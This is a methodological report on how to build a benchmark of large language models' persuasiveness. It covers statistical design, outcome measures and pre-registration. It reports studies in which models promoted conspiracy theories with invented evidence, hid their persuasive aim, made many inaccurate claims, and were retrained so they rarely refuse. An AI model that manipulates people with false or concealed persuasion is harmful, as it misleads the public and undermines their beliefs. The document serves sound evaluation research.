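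In the first three experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten policy positions. They then chatted with an AI or a human, without being told which, and rated the position again. A typical conversation had six turns and lasted 14 minutes. The control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something non-political.

The researchers worked hard to find good opponents and motivate them. The best persuaders in most groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they voted on which issues everybody would argue about.

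| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect compared with placebo conversation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | Thirteen practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | About eight more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |

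The AI systems, which included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, moved people by about 13 points. That was 8.2 points more than ordinary workers and 4.6 more than the debaters before coaching. A researcher who had recruited only ordinary workers would have found a lead nearly twice as large as one who had recruited only these debaters, so a claim that AI is "more persuasive than humans" is hard to interpret without knowing which humans it was compared with.

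The researchers made 318 estimates of individual persuaders' effects, counting coached debaters twice. Even the highest, 9.9 points, was 4 points below the AI average. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or open questions than on facts, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the others. The persuaders chose their own approach, so this isn't a clean test of moral reframing, but it gives no sign that people are better at it than the models in the previous section.

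#### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI, read its instructions and see how far each of their conversations had shifted the other person's view. They could also look up what the AI would have written at any point in an old transcript. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point (interval −0.5 to 2.5).

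Limiting the length and speed of the AI's messages had a much larger effect. The debaters had averaged 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds to write each one, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. Hackenburg and colleagues added a group in which the AI had to write messages of about 50 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending each one. Its advantage over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (interval −1.7 to 1.6).

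Getting the length right took some ingenuity, because models followed word limits only loosely. Every day, the researchers calculated a new target from the messages so far:

new target = (E − p × M) ÷ (1 − p)

E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average up to that day, and p is the share of the planned sample already collected. Suppose the debaters average 51 words and the model has averaged 57 over the first half of the sample. The new target is (51 − 0.5 × 57) ÷ 0.5 = 45 words. If the model's remaining messages average 45 words, its overall average will be 51. A benchmark could use the same method to equalise the length of messages with different moral frames.

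The tie is good evidence that the AI's lead depended on how much it could write in the time available. It doesn't show whether the delay, the length or the number of claims mattered, because the limits changed all three together. The slowed AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Its match with the debaters was also imperfect, because its conversations averaged 6.4 turns and theirs 4.7. The AI therefore wrote roughly 350 words per conversation and the debaters about 280, for the same effect.

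Whether a fair comparison should include such limits depends on the research question. A regulator who wants to know what happens when a campaign replaces its staff with chatbots should let the AI run at full speed, since the campaign would. Someone studying whether models choose better arguments than people should equalise speed and length. The humans may also have been at a disadvantage because they couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, and because they were all strangers to the people they were trying to persuade.

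The fourth experiment had the canvassers raise money for Save the Children, a charity their firm had worked for, because they might do better at their own job. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a placebo conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 by 21 pence.

The placebo conversation also helped with dropout. In Chen, Kalla and Le's first experiment, between 1.4% and 2.0% of the people assigned to a chatbot had no final answer, compared with 0.25% of those assigned to the placebo. Losses this small can't explain a 20-point effect, but they could matter for a benchmark meant to detect differences of 1 or 2 points. In Hackenburg and colleagues' first two experiments, dropout was lower in both the AI and the placebo groups than in the groups with human persuaders.

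### The same human message in every round

Chen's two teams have in effect tried repeating a fixed reference message in every run. They showed the same immigration advertisement and the same placebo video to people from the same recruitment platform, Prolific, in March and again in August 2025.

| | March 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement compared with placebo | 19.1 | 13.5 |
| Models compared with placebo | 20.3 | 20.3 |
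| Models' lead | 1.2 | 6.8 |

The figures are in percentage points of support. The March model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was given instructions based on canvassers' training materials. The August figure is the average for four newer models.

Compared with the placebo, the newer models were no more persuasive than the older ones. But the advertisement's effect fell by more than a quarter, a drop that chance would produce only about once or twice in a hundred tries. The August participants already favoured the policy somewhat more, so there may have been fewer people left to persuade. If this made everyone harder to persuade, the newer models must have been better than the older ones to get the same result. Researchers could not have detected this possible improvement without the advertisement as a second comparison.

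A repeated message also helps researchers find faults. If the minimum-wage video had been a standard part of a benchmark, the researchers would have known immediately from an effect near zero that something was wrong with the survey. A repeated message also gives the public a useful comparison, since few people know whether 10 points on an agreement scale is a lot.

But the advertisement's effect may instead have fallen because some of the August participants had already seen it in March, or because the news had made it out of date. In that case the models' lead grew without the models improving. A 2015 article on military spending would be even more vulnerable to this problem, because a war or a new budget could make it look out of date. The result also depends on how the outcome is measured. On the full five-point agreement scale, the advertisement's effect fell from 0.51 to 0.41 points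 while the models' effect rose from 0.48 to 0.57, so the models appeared to improve somewhat even when compared with the placebo.

Expressing a model's effect as a multiple of a human message's effect also makes the result less precise. Suppose a human message moves people by 4 points, with a standard error of 1, and a model moves them by 10. The human message's true effect could easily be anywhere from 2 to 6 points, so the model might be five times as persuasive or less than twice as persuasive. In a benchmark, such ratios would change greatly from one round to the next because of noise alone.

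These objections apply mainly to using one human message as the unit of measurement, and much less to including it. The main score should remain the difference from a placebo conversation, with the human message's effect reported beside it. The comparison would depend less on any single text if researchers used three or four human messages and gave each person in the group one of them at random. When a message goes stale, researchers can use both it and its replacement for one round before retiring it, much as statisticians do when a product in a price index disappears from the shops. If all the messages weaken together, the participants have probably become harder to persuade, but if only one weakens, the problem is probably with that message.

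Live experts are too expensive to include every time the benchmark is run. At £140 an hour, the canvassers' 975 conversations about policy would cost around £32,000 in wages, not counting the time they spent waiting for a partner. Experts also change between rounds, since they practise and learn from the AI. An occasional contest with them, using the same issues and placebo as the benchmark, would show how its scores compare with those of skilled people.

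## Outcome measures and pre-registration

In tests on in-state tuition, the persuasive effect of language models grew between March and August 2025 on a five-point agreement scale, but not in the share of people who supported the policy. Researchers who see both results before choosing a measure can pick the one that supports the conclusion they want. A benchmark therefore needs one main outcome measure, which researchers publicly specify before they collect any data.

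### Scales and cut-offs

In most of the large chatbot experiments, participants rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) averaged three such ratings in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, as did the UK experiments on persuasion strategies. Cronbach's alpha for the three was 0.90 among their 1,500 British participants, so the ratings measured much the same attitude.

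A five-point item misses many small shifts, because someone whose mild agreement becomes firmer may tick "agree" both times. A single item with few options is riskier still. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) measured opinions on defence spending with one question, answered from 1 to 8. That scale has no midpoint, so people without a view have to lean one way, and a small shift from 4 to 5 looks like a change of side.

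Recoding answers as support or no support discards even more information. Suppose Model A moves each of 100 people up by 6 points, 20 of whom started just below the midpoint of 50. Model B moves ten firm opponents from 20 to 80 and has no effect on the other 90.

| | Average change | Rise in share above 50 | Share who moved 40 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6 points | 20 percentage points | 0% |
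| Model B | 6 points | 10 percentage points | 10% |

The average can be the same whether a message shifts everyone slightly or changes a few people's minds. Model A looks twice as persuasive when measured by the share of people above 50, but only because so many started near that cut-off.

The same problem occurs in real results. Costello and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory, and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against. Yet only 7% of people moved at least 40 points towards the model's side when it argued for the theory, compared with 16% when it argued against.

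In the contests with canvassers and debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues report that 48% of those who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. The 48% figure sounds much larger than the AI's average effect of about 13 points, although both describe the same experiments. It also probably includes some opponents who would have crossed the midpoint after a chat about an unrelated topic, such as pets, so it doesn't by itself measure the AI's effect.

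The average of several 0–100 ratings is the safest main outcome for a benchmark. The public will find the share of supporters easier to understand, so researchers should report it too, with a cut-off they chose in advance.

### Asking before and after

Most of the variation in people's answers after a conversation comes from what they thought beforehand. Researchers can remove much of it by asking the same question twice and fitting this regression:

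rating after = b₀ + b₁ × treated + b₂ × rating before + error

The variable `treated` is 1 for people who talked to the persuasive model and 0 for the control group, so b₁ is the average treatment effect. If the two ratings have a correlation of r, including the first rating in the regression multiplies the standard error of b₁ by about √(1 − r²). A correlation of 0.8 would reduce the standard error by about 40%.

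Many political scientists avoided this design because they feared that asking participants for their views before the treatment would change their answers afterward. *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) compared the designs in six experiments and found large gains in precision and no significant difference in the treatment effects. Many researchers then adopted the design.

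In a much larger test, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025, *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*) ran six well-known experiments in each of three samples, with 13,163 Americans in total. They randomly chose which experiments would measure each person's opinion twice. Measuring opinions twice cut the standard error by a median of 49%, but it also shrank the effects by about 20% (interval 11.5% to 28.5%).

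In half of these experiments, each person answered two versions of a question, such as one about "welfare" and another about "assistance to the poor". In the other half, participants gave a rating before and after a single treatment, as in a chatbot test, and the median reduction in standard error was 41%. With that reduction, a researcher could get the same precision with about a third of the participants (0.59² ≈ 0.35).

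One explanation for the shrinkage is that people want to seem consistent. McDonald and Hanmer (2023) call this the "opinion anchor" hypothesis in *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments*. But many people don't notice that they have changed their answer. In Jordan and colleagues' study, half of the participants who gave a different answer the second time said that their view had stayed the same. This is also a reason not to rely on asking people whether a chatbot changed their mind.

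Jordan and colleagues found that effects shrank more among people who correctly judged whether their answers had changed. This is weak evidence for the consistency explanation, because about 83% of those people had given the same answer twice, and a group selected this way would show small effects whatever the reason.

Whether to ask participants for their views both before and after the message, rather than only after, depends on what the benchmark is for. If a single rating afterwards would estimate a model's effect with a standard error of s, and asking twice reduces that error to 0.59s but makes the estimate 20% too low, then asking twice is more accurate overall only if the true effect is smaller than about 4s. For a model that moves people by 10 points, with s equal to 1, asking once would be better.

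Asking participants for a rating both before and after the message is better for ranking models than asking only afterwards. A true gap of 1 point between two models shrinks to 0.8, but the noise shrinks more, so the gap becomes about 1.4 times as large relative to the noise. This assumes the shrinkage is similar for every model. A benchmark could measure the shrinkage directly by leaving out the first rating for a random fifth of participants.

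These experiments used question wordings and short texts, so the shrinkage may differ after a ten-minute conversation. Waiting longer between the two ratings probably won't remove it, since it was slightly larger when more questions separated them.

The first rating also helps with differential attrition, in which participants drop out at different rates in different conditions. In the experiments on persuasion strategies, Hackenburg and colleagues lost between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants after assignment, with some differences between conditions. They reran the analysis assuming that everyone who left had kept their original opinion, and the main results held.

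### Pleasing the researcher

A demand effect occurs when participants guess what the researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly. The hoped-for result is easy to guess in a chatbot test because participants rate a policy, hear ten minutes of arguments for it and then rate it again.

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five published experiments with more than 12,000 people and told a random subset what the researchers expected. This did not change the results. Even paying people to answer as expected changed the results only in some cases, but the pooled results showed no detectable difference.

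In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (2018), de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth deliberately encouraged demand effects in 11 standard tasks to find out how large they could be. Their bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations. If answers on a 0–100 scale had a standard deviation of 25, that would be about 3 points. This is small beside a 10-point effect but larger than many differences between models. Such a bias would mostly cancel out in comparisons between models, unless one model's aim was more obvious. In their review *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (2026), de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson conclude that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem.

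A chatbot experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggests that participants were not mainly trying to do what was expected of them. One group saw no label, another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label, and a third also read the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its aim. The conversations moved these groups by 12.6, 13.1 and 6.3 points. If participants had mainly been trying to meet expectations, telling them the chatbot's aim should not have halved its effect. The evidence isn't conclusive, because people may be happy to help a researcher but not the campaign the chatbot supposedly represented. Some may also have guessed that the researchers expected them to resist.

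Telling participants about the model's aim changed the score by nearly 7 points, so two laboratories that explain the chatbot differently will get different benchmark scores from the same model.

The wording of the second question can also create demand effects. In the experiment on defence spending, participants were not told that the chatbots framed the issue in different ways, but they were afterwards asked "to reassess your opinion", which is close to telling them that they should have changed their minds. Repeating the original question word for word avoids this.

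### Several conversations per person

Researchers can save money by having each participant talk to several models, but the first conversation may affect how people respond to the second. Suppose Model A is truly 2 points more persuasive than Model B. Talking to A makes people wary, so their next conversation moves them 3 points less, while talking to B reduces the next effect by only 1 point. In the second round, A's measured effect is 1 point too low because its participants have already talked to B, and B's is 3 points too low because its participants have already talked to A. A's lead in that round therefore appears to be 2 − 1 + 3 = 4 points, and averaging it with the 2-point lead from the first round gives 3.

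Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, show that this average is correct only if both treatments have the same average carryover. Many researchers test for a difference in carryover and combine the rounds if they find none, but the test failed to detect an artificial difference that Liu and Zhang added to real data. They advise researchers to argue in advance that the carryover should be equal, and to report how large a difference would overturn the result. The first round alone always gives a valid comparison, so a benchmark's designers could pre-register it as the main analysis.

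### What to register

A researcher can run 12 different analyses by choosing among three scales, choosing between two rules for excluding participants, and deciding whether to adjust for party. If the researcher tries them all and reports only the best result, the chance of finding a difference between two identical models is well over the usual 5%. Pre-registering the analysis prevents this kind of selection, or at least lets readers notice it.

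A developer may have an incentive to find no effect, since a low persuasion score makes a model easier to release. Finding no significant difference is easy with a small sample or a noisy question. An equivalence test addresses this problem by requiring researchers to state in advance the largest difference they would treat as negligible, then test whether the effect is smaller. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr set this limit at 3.7 points. They estimated the effect of the AI label at 0.06, with a 90% interval from −1.97 to 2.08, so they could conclude that any effect was smaller than the limit. A benchmark for ranking models would need a tighter limit.

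A registered report, like Voelkel and colleagues' climate megastudy, goes further than pre-registration because the journal commits in advance to publishing the results. But the process is slow. The megastudy took 29 months from accepted plan to publication, and a developer might replace its main model several times in that period. Reviewers could instead approve one protocol for the whole benchmark, and researchers could file a short, dated addendum for each new model.

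The protocol and addendum should together fix the following:

| Item | What to state in advance |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact dated version, and what happens if the developer changes it during the study |
| System prompt | The full instructions to the model, including any personal data it receives |
| Sampling settings | How randomly the model picks its words, and whether software chooses among several candidate replies |
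| Tools | Whether the model can search the web, run code or remember earlier conversations |
| Length limits | Minimum and maximum turns, words per message, and any delay before replies |
| Issues and stances | The full list, and how the software assigns them to people |
| Information for participants | What people learn about the chatbot and its aim |
| Exclusions | Every attention check and eligibility rule, and how to treat people who drop out |
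| Refusals | How to identify them and how to score them |
| Primary outcome | The exact questions, the scale and when people answer |
| Estimator | The regression equation, its control variables and its standard errors |
| Multiple tests | Which comparisons belong together, and the correction for making several |

A product name isn't enough to identify a model. Hackenburg and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-4o that probably differed only in OpenAI's post-training, and the version from March 2025 was 3.5 points more persuasive than the one from August 2024. Models can also change during a study. While Costello and colleagues were collecting data on Gemini 3 Pro, Google upgraded the service to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

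The choice of issues can raise or lower every score. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr picked 60 issues on which chatbots had already proved persuasive, to test whether disclosure would weaken a strong effect. A developer that dropped those issues from its test would make its model look safer. Participants' starting opinions also affect scores. In the contests with human experts, the AI's lead was 8.7 points among people fairly opposed to the policy (the 25th percentile of initial agreement), compared with 3.7 points among those fairly favourable to it (the 75th percentile).

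Exclusion rules should, where possible, use only information collected before random assignment. Costello and colleagues accepted people who rated their belief in a conspiracy theory between 25 and 75, and applied this rule before assigning anyone to a chatbot. The same rule can also exclude many more people from one recruitment platform than from another. Jordan and colleagues dropped people who failed at least two of six quality checks, which removed 681 of the people recruited through Lucid but only 38 of a similar number from Prolific.

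The estimator must account for differences between issues. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used a regression with a random intercept for each issue, which allows average support to differ between policies. Researchers should also decide in advance which models to analyse together. In their registered analysis of all their models, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that ten times more computing power increased persuasion by 1.59 points. When they later split the models into two groups, the estimate was 1.83 for those they had trained for conversation themselves and 0.32, with an interval that included zero, for those that developers had fully trained. The split is informative, and they rightly report that they had not registered it.

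Comparing seven models in pairs takes 21 tests, so some pairs will probably appear to differ by chance. Holm's method, which Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used, corrects for this by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests. If it is below that threshold, the next smallest is compared with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails. *DeliberationBench*, the study of how chatbots shift views on policy, compared six models on 12 topics and found a difference on one topic, with p = 0.01. The threshold for the smallest of 12 p-values is about 0.004, so this difference is not significant after Holm's correction.

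Researchers will sometimes have to depart from a pre-registered plan. Costello and colleagues pre-registered three of their four experiments and listed every departure. They labeled the remaining experiment exploratory, although it repeated a pre-registered design with only the model's instructions changed.

### When the model refuses

A model that won't argue for its assigned side complicates scoring. In their final experiment, Costello and colleagues told four models to promote a conspiracy theory and allowed them to invent evidence. The table shows how often each model complied and how far belief moved among all participants assigned to it.

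| Model | Complied | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 openly refused in 15.6% of conversations. In another 62.5% it argued against the conspiracy theory, which is why belief fell.

Scoring every assigned participant measures the product that people use. For a regulator asking what would happen if somebody gave GPT-5.2 these instructions, −14 is the right answer. But that score is a poor guide to what the model could do if a user got around its safeguards, since a model that can lower belief by 14 points in a short conversation is clearly persuasive.

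Scoring only the conversations in which the model complied comes closer to measuring capability, but it undoes the random assignment, just as dropping conversations with the wrong moral frame would. GPT-5.2 may have complied mostly on the mildest theories, whose believers may be easier to persuade. In their first three experiments, Costello and colleagues addressed this by estimating whether the model would also have complied with the opposite instruction, then comparing conversations in which it would have argued for either side.

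Refusals substantially reduced the average effect in their third experiment. GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when the researchers let it invent evidence, but by only 4.6 when they told it to use accurate arguments. Under the second instruction, it failed to argue for the theory in 14.8% of conversations, and belief in those fell by 14.4 points. The other conversations must therefore have raised belief by about 8 points. Non-compliance accounts for a little less than half of the 7.3-point difference between the two conditions, and less persuasive arguments account for the rest.

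Testing a version of the model that rarely refuses is a cleaner way to measure capability. Costello and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o retrained by the research organisation FAR.AI. The retrained model was not significantly more persuasive than the ordinary version, which already complied 97% of the time. Developers can produce such versions of their own models more easily than outsiders can.

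A benchmark should calculate its main score from all assigned participants and report the model's compliance rate next to it. If the benchmark claims to measure capability, it should add a separate run with a version of the model that doesn't refuse. It also needs a fixed definition of compliance. Costello and colleagues had another model judge compliance from the first substantial reply, and its judgements agreed with human coders 84% of the time. Using the first reply makes sense because later replies depend more on how the participant reacts.

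### Accuracy

A high persuasion score can come from good or invented evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues had a model with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. It rated 81% of the claims above 50, which they counted as accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate.

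| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims rated accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer instead of older GPT-4o | +3.50 | −12.5 |
| Choosing replies with a model trained to predict persuasion | +2.32 | −2.2 |
| Training on earlier persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.9 |

When Hackenburg and colleagues told the newer GPT-4o to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The difference in the number of inaccurate claims was larger, because the model made about 25 claims per conversation when told to use information and fewer than ten otherwise. That works out to nine or ten inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about two.

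The inaccurate claims may be a side effect of making many claims rather than the reason people change their minds. Across conditions, Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that inaccurate claims added to persuasion once they accounted for the total number of claims. They also told one model to use fabricated information, and it did not become more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction increased the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

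Accuracy seems to reduce persuasiveness more when the conclusion itself is false. When GPT-4o complied with the instruction to be truthful, it was only 64% as effective at promoting conspiracies as before. Still, the share of false claims didn't determine how persuasive a model was. When the four newer models promoted conspiracies, 89% of Gemini 3 Pro's claims were false, compared with 41% of Claude Opus 4.6's, yet Claude raised belief at least as much.

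Models can also mislead with true statements. In the most accurate quarter of GPT-4o's conversations promoting conspiracies, belief still rose by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment. A benchmark should report the number and share of inaccurate claims, but a good accuracy score doesn't mean that people ended up with accurate beliefs. The benchmark also needs a fixed cut-off for counting a claim as inaccurate. Costello and colleagues counted a claim as false if it scored below 40, so a claim that scored 45 would not be false in their study but would be inaccurate in another study with a higher cut-off.

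### Moralised attitudes

Two messages can change opinions equally but differ in how they affect the way people think about an issue. In *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes*, Kodapanakkal and colleagues ran three experiments with 4,756 Americans, who read a moral argument, a non-moral argument or a control message about new technologies such as hiring algorithms. Both kinds of argument turned people against the technologies. The moral arguments also led people to see the issue more as a matter of right and wrong, and made them less willing to compromise. The non-moral arguments made people see it less in moral terms.

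A particular concern for tests of moral reframing is that a model that argues from people's values could get the same score as one that argues from costs, while making political disagreements harder to settle. The experiments used static messages about fairly unfamiliar technologies, so the effect may differ in conversations about long-standing disputes. Researchers could easily check this by asking, after measuring the main outcome, how strongly people see the issue as a moral one and whether they would accept a compromise.

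### Comparing chatbots with deliberation

None of these measures shows whether a change of opinion was for the better. *DeliberationBench* uses deliberative polls as its standard, in which organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issue in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. The idea is that people who disagree about taxes may still agree this is a fair way to change somebody's mind.

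The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls. They had 4,088 people either discuss a group of related proposals with one of six models or, in the control group, chat about travel. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone. On average, opinions moved in directions that resembled the changes in the polls. This association was significant for the questions on American politics (p = 0.02) and for those on chatbots (p = 0.01), but did not appear in the control group.

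The two processes affected polarisation differently. In the polls, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans fell by 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale. After the conversations with models, it was practically unchanged. The researchers suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but they did not test this.

The researchers acknowledge that the standard is open to dispute. Somebody has to choose the experts and write the briefing materials, and no choice is completely neutral. The method also comes from Western liberal democracy, and people from other traditions may have different ideas about how opinions should form. Polls go out of date too, which is why the researchers left out immigration. Finally, a model might have important information that the poll's participants never heard, in which case moving people in the opposite direction from the poll would be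 an improvement.

A correlation across questions also doesn't measure the size of the changes. A model could move people in the same directions as the poll but five times as far, and still have a perfect correlation. The measure also works better for models that discuss an issue freely than for models with an assigned side. If software assigns the sides at random, the direction in which people move mostly reflects the assignment. A benchmark could run a separate group where the model has no assigned side, and compare only that group with the polls. The researchers advise developers not to train models to match the polls, and to examine large disagreements one question at a time.

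## Effect sizes, sample sizes and model rankings

A benchmark can rank models wrongly even with a fixed main question and analysis plan. A difference between two scores means little unless we know their unit, how much chance could have affected them, and whether the models would rank the same on other issues.

### Calculating an effect

Suppose 400 people talk to a model that argues for a policy and another 400 have a placebo conversation. Everyone rates the policy from 0 to 100 before and after their conversation. The averages are invented.

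| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 44 | 54 |
| Placebo | 46 | 46 |

The ratings have a standard deviation of 25 in both groups, and people's first and second ratings have a correlation of 0.8.

The raw mean difference compares the two groups afterwards, and its standard error measures how far chance typically moves the estimate:

difference = 54 − 46 = 8

standard error = √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂) = √(25²/400 + 25²/400) ≈ 1.77

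Here s is each group's standard deviation and n is its size. The 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives 4.5 to 11.5.

By chance, the model's group started 2 points lower, so the raw difference is probably too small. The covariate-adjusted difference corrects for this:

adjusted difference = (54 − 46) − b × (44 − 46) = 8 + 0.8 × 2 = 9.6

The slope b, here 0.8, is the average rise in the second rating for each extra point on the first. Adjustment also removes the variation that the first rating predicts, leaving a residual standard deviation of 25 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 15. The standard error falls to about 1.06, and the interval narrows to 7.5–11.7.

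A standardised difference divides the effect by a standard deviation, which is meant to make results from different scales comparable:

d = 9.6 ÷ 25 ≈ 0.38

A researcher who divided by the residual standard deviation of 15 would report 0.64 for the same data. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) reports a d of 0.59 for a change in participants' average attitude from 25.41 before a conversation to 35.78 after it. Dividing that change by the standard deviation before the conversation (13.80) gives 0.75, and dividing it by the standard deviation after (22.15) gives 0.47. Any of these values is defensible, but readers need to know which standard deviation the researchers used.

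### Three kinds of point

A "10-point effect" can mean 10 points on an agreement scale, a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of supporters, or 0.10 standard deviations. In their contests between AI and human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues use "pp" for points of agreement, the share of opponents who changed sides, and pence donated out of a £1 bonus.

Converting one unit into another requires knowing how people's answers are distributed. The table shows what happens when a message moves everyone by 5 points on a 0–100 scale, assuming answers follow a bell curve.

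| Average before | Standard deviation | Standardised effect | Rise in share above 50 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 0.20 | 7.9 |
| 30 | 25 | 0.20 | 6.2 |
| 50 | 15 | 0.33 | 13.1 |

An experiment limited to people near the middle of the scale will tend to show a large standardised effect and a large rise in support, even if its message is no more persuasive than those in other experiments.

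The conversion rate between scale points and percentage points also varies in real data. In the August 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, the models moved people by 0.57 points on a five-point scale on in-state tuition, and the share on the model's side rose by 20.3 percentage points. On the minimum wage, the figures were 0.52 points and 13.6 percentage points. A full scale point therefore corresponded to about 36 percentage points on tuition and 26 on the minimum wage.

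Odds ratios, which Akbulut and colleagues report for outcomes such as flipped beliefs and commitments of money, have the same problem. An odds ratio of 2 could mean a rise from 10% to 18% or from 50% to 67%.

### Is Claude more persuasive than Grok?

On in-state tuition, Claude Sonnet 4 raised the share of supporters by 0.224 (standard error 0.014) and Grok 4 raised it by 0.188 (0.013). Someone with only these published figures might compare the models like this:

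gap = 0.224 − 0.188 = 0.036

standard error = √(0.014² + 0.013²) ≈ 0.019

interval = 0.036 ± 1.96 × 0.019, or about −0.001 to 0.073

The interval just includes zero, so Claude's lead could be due to chance. But this formula is only right for independent estimates, and these two are not independent, because both subtract the result of the same placebo group. If that group happened to contain too many supporters, both models' scores would be too low by the same amount, and the gap between them would not change:

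(Claude − placebo) − (Grok − placebo) = Claude − Grok

The calculation above counts the placebo group's chance variation twice, even though that variation cancels out. Chen and colleagues' tables imply that about 1,030 people talked to each model about tuition and 2,009 were in the placebo group. If answers varied equally in every group, the correct standard error is about 0.0155, and the interval runs from roughly 0.006 to 0.066. The interval would still exclude zero if the placebo group's variance were only half that of the other groups.

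A researcher with the original data doesn't need this approximation. The simplest method is to drop the placebo group and fit the previous section's regression to the people who talked to either model, with `treated` set to 1 for Claude and 0 for Grok. The coefficient b₁ is then the gap between the two models, with its own standard error. Hackenburg and colleagues made direct comparisons like this in their UK experiments on persuasion strategies. Against the control group, the newer version of GPT-4o scored 11.76 points and the older one 8.62, a difference of 3.14, while the direct comparison gave 3.50. Small discrepancies are normal when two regressions use different sets of people.

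The corrected interval still overstates the evidence for Claude, because Claude and Grok had the highest and lowest scores of four models, and picking the extremes after seeing the results makes a large gap more likely. The p-value is about 0.02, but four models make six pairs, so Holm's method requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.008. Claude also led Grok by 0.032 on the minimum wage. Combining the two gaps gives about 0.034 with a standard error of 0.010, which easily meets Holm's threshold and establishes Claude's lead over Grok on these two issues.

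The rankings below Claude are much less certain. GPT-4.1 came ahead of Grok on tuition by 0.002 and behind it on the minimum wage by 0.010. On tuition, Gemini 2.5 Flash beat GPT-4.1 when Chen and colleagues counted supporters, but GPT-4.1 was slightly ahead on the full five-point scale. A numbered list from first to fourth would hide this uncertainty, so a benchmark should publish the gap between each pair of models with its interval, and describe models as tied if the data can't separate them.

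### How many people a comparison needs

Power is the chance that an experiment will find a significant difference if a difference of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. An estimate is significant when it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the estimate would fall below that threshold half the time. Because 80% of estimates fall no more than 0.84 standard errors below the true difference, 80% power requires a true difference of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors.

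For two groups of n people, a residual standard deviation of σ and a true gap of δ, this gives:

n = 2 × 2.8² × σ² ÷ δ²

With a residual standard deviation of 20 and a true gap of 2 points, n is 2 × 7.84 × 400 ÷ 4, or about 1,570 people per model. A 1-point gap would require four times as many people, about 6,300. Reducing the residual standard deviation to 15, perhaps with a better questionnaire, would cut the number for a 2-point gap to about 880.

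Ranking several models takes more people than comparing two. Four models make six pairs, and reaching the strictest of Holm's thresholds 80% of the time would take about 2,420 people per model. The placebo group should also be larger than the others because every model's score depends on it. For a given total number of people, the scores of k models are most precise when the placebo group is √k times the size of each model's group. With four models, the placebo group should be twice as large, which is almost exactly the proportion Chen and colleagues used on tuition.

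### Why the matching effect needs so many more

The matching effect is an interaction, so chance affects four averages instead of two. Suppose N people read either a fairness article or a loyalty article, and half of the readers of each article are liberals. The standard error of the overall difference between the articles, with N/2 people in each group, is

√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

The interaction compares four groups of N/4 people, so its standard error is

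√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The standard error of the interaction is twice that of the overall difference. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, detecting an interaction as large as the overall difference takes four times as many people. If the interaction is half as large, it takes sixteen times as many. The statistician Andrew Gelman popularized this calculation in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018).

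The table applies the formulas to a residual standard deviation of 20 and 80% power.

| What the experiment has to detect | Standard error | Total number of people |
|---|---|---|
| 2-point difference between two articles or models | 2σ/√N | 3,140 |
| 2-point interaction | 4σ/√N | 12,500 |
| 1-point interaction | 4σ/√N | 50,200 |
| 2-point difference between two models' interactions | 8σ/√N | 50,200 |

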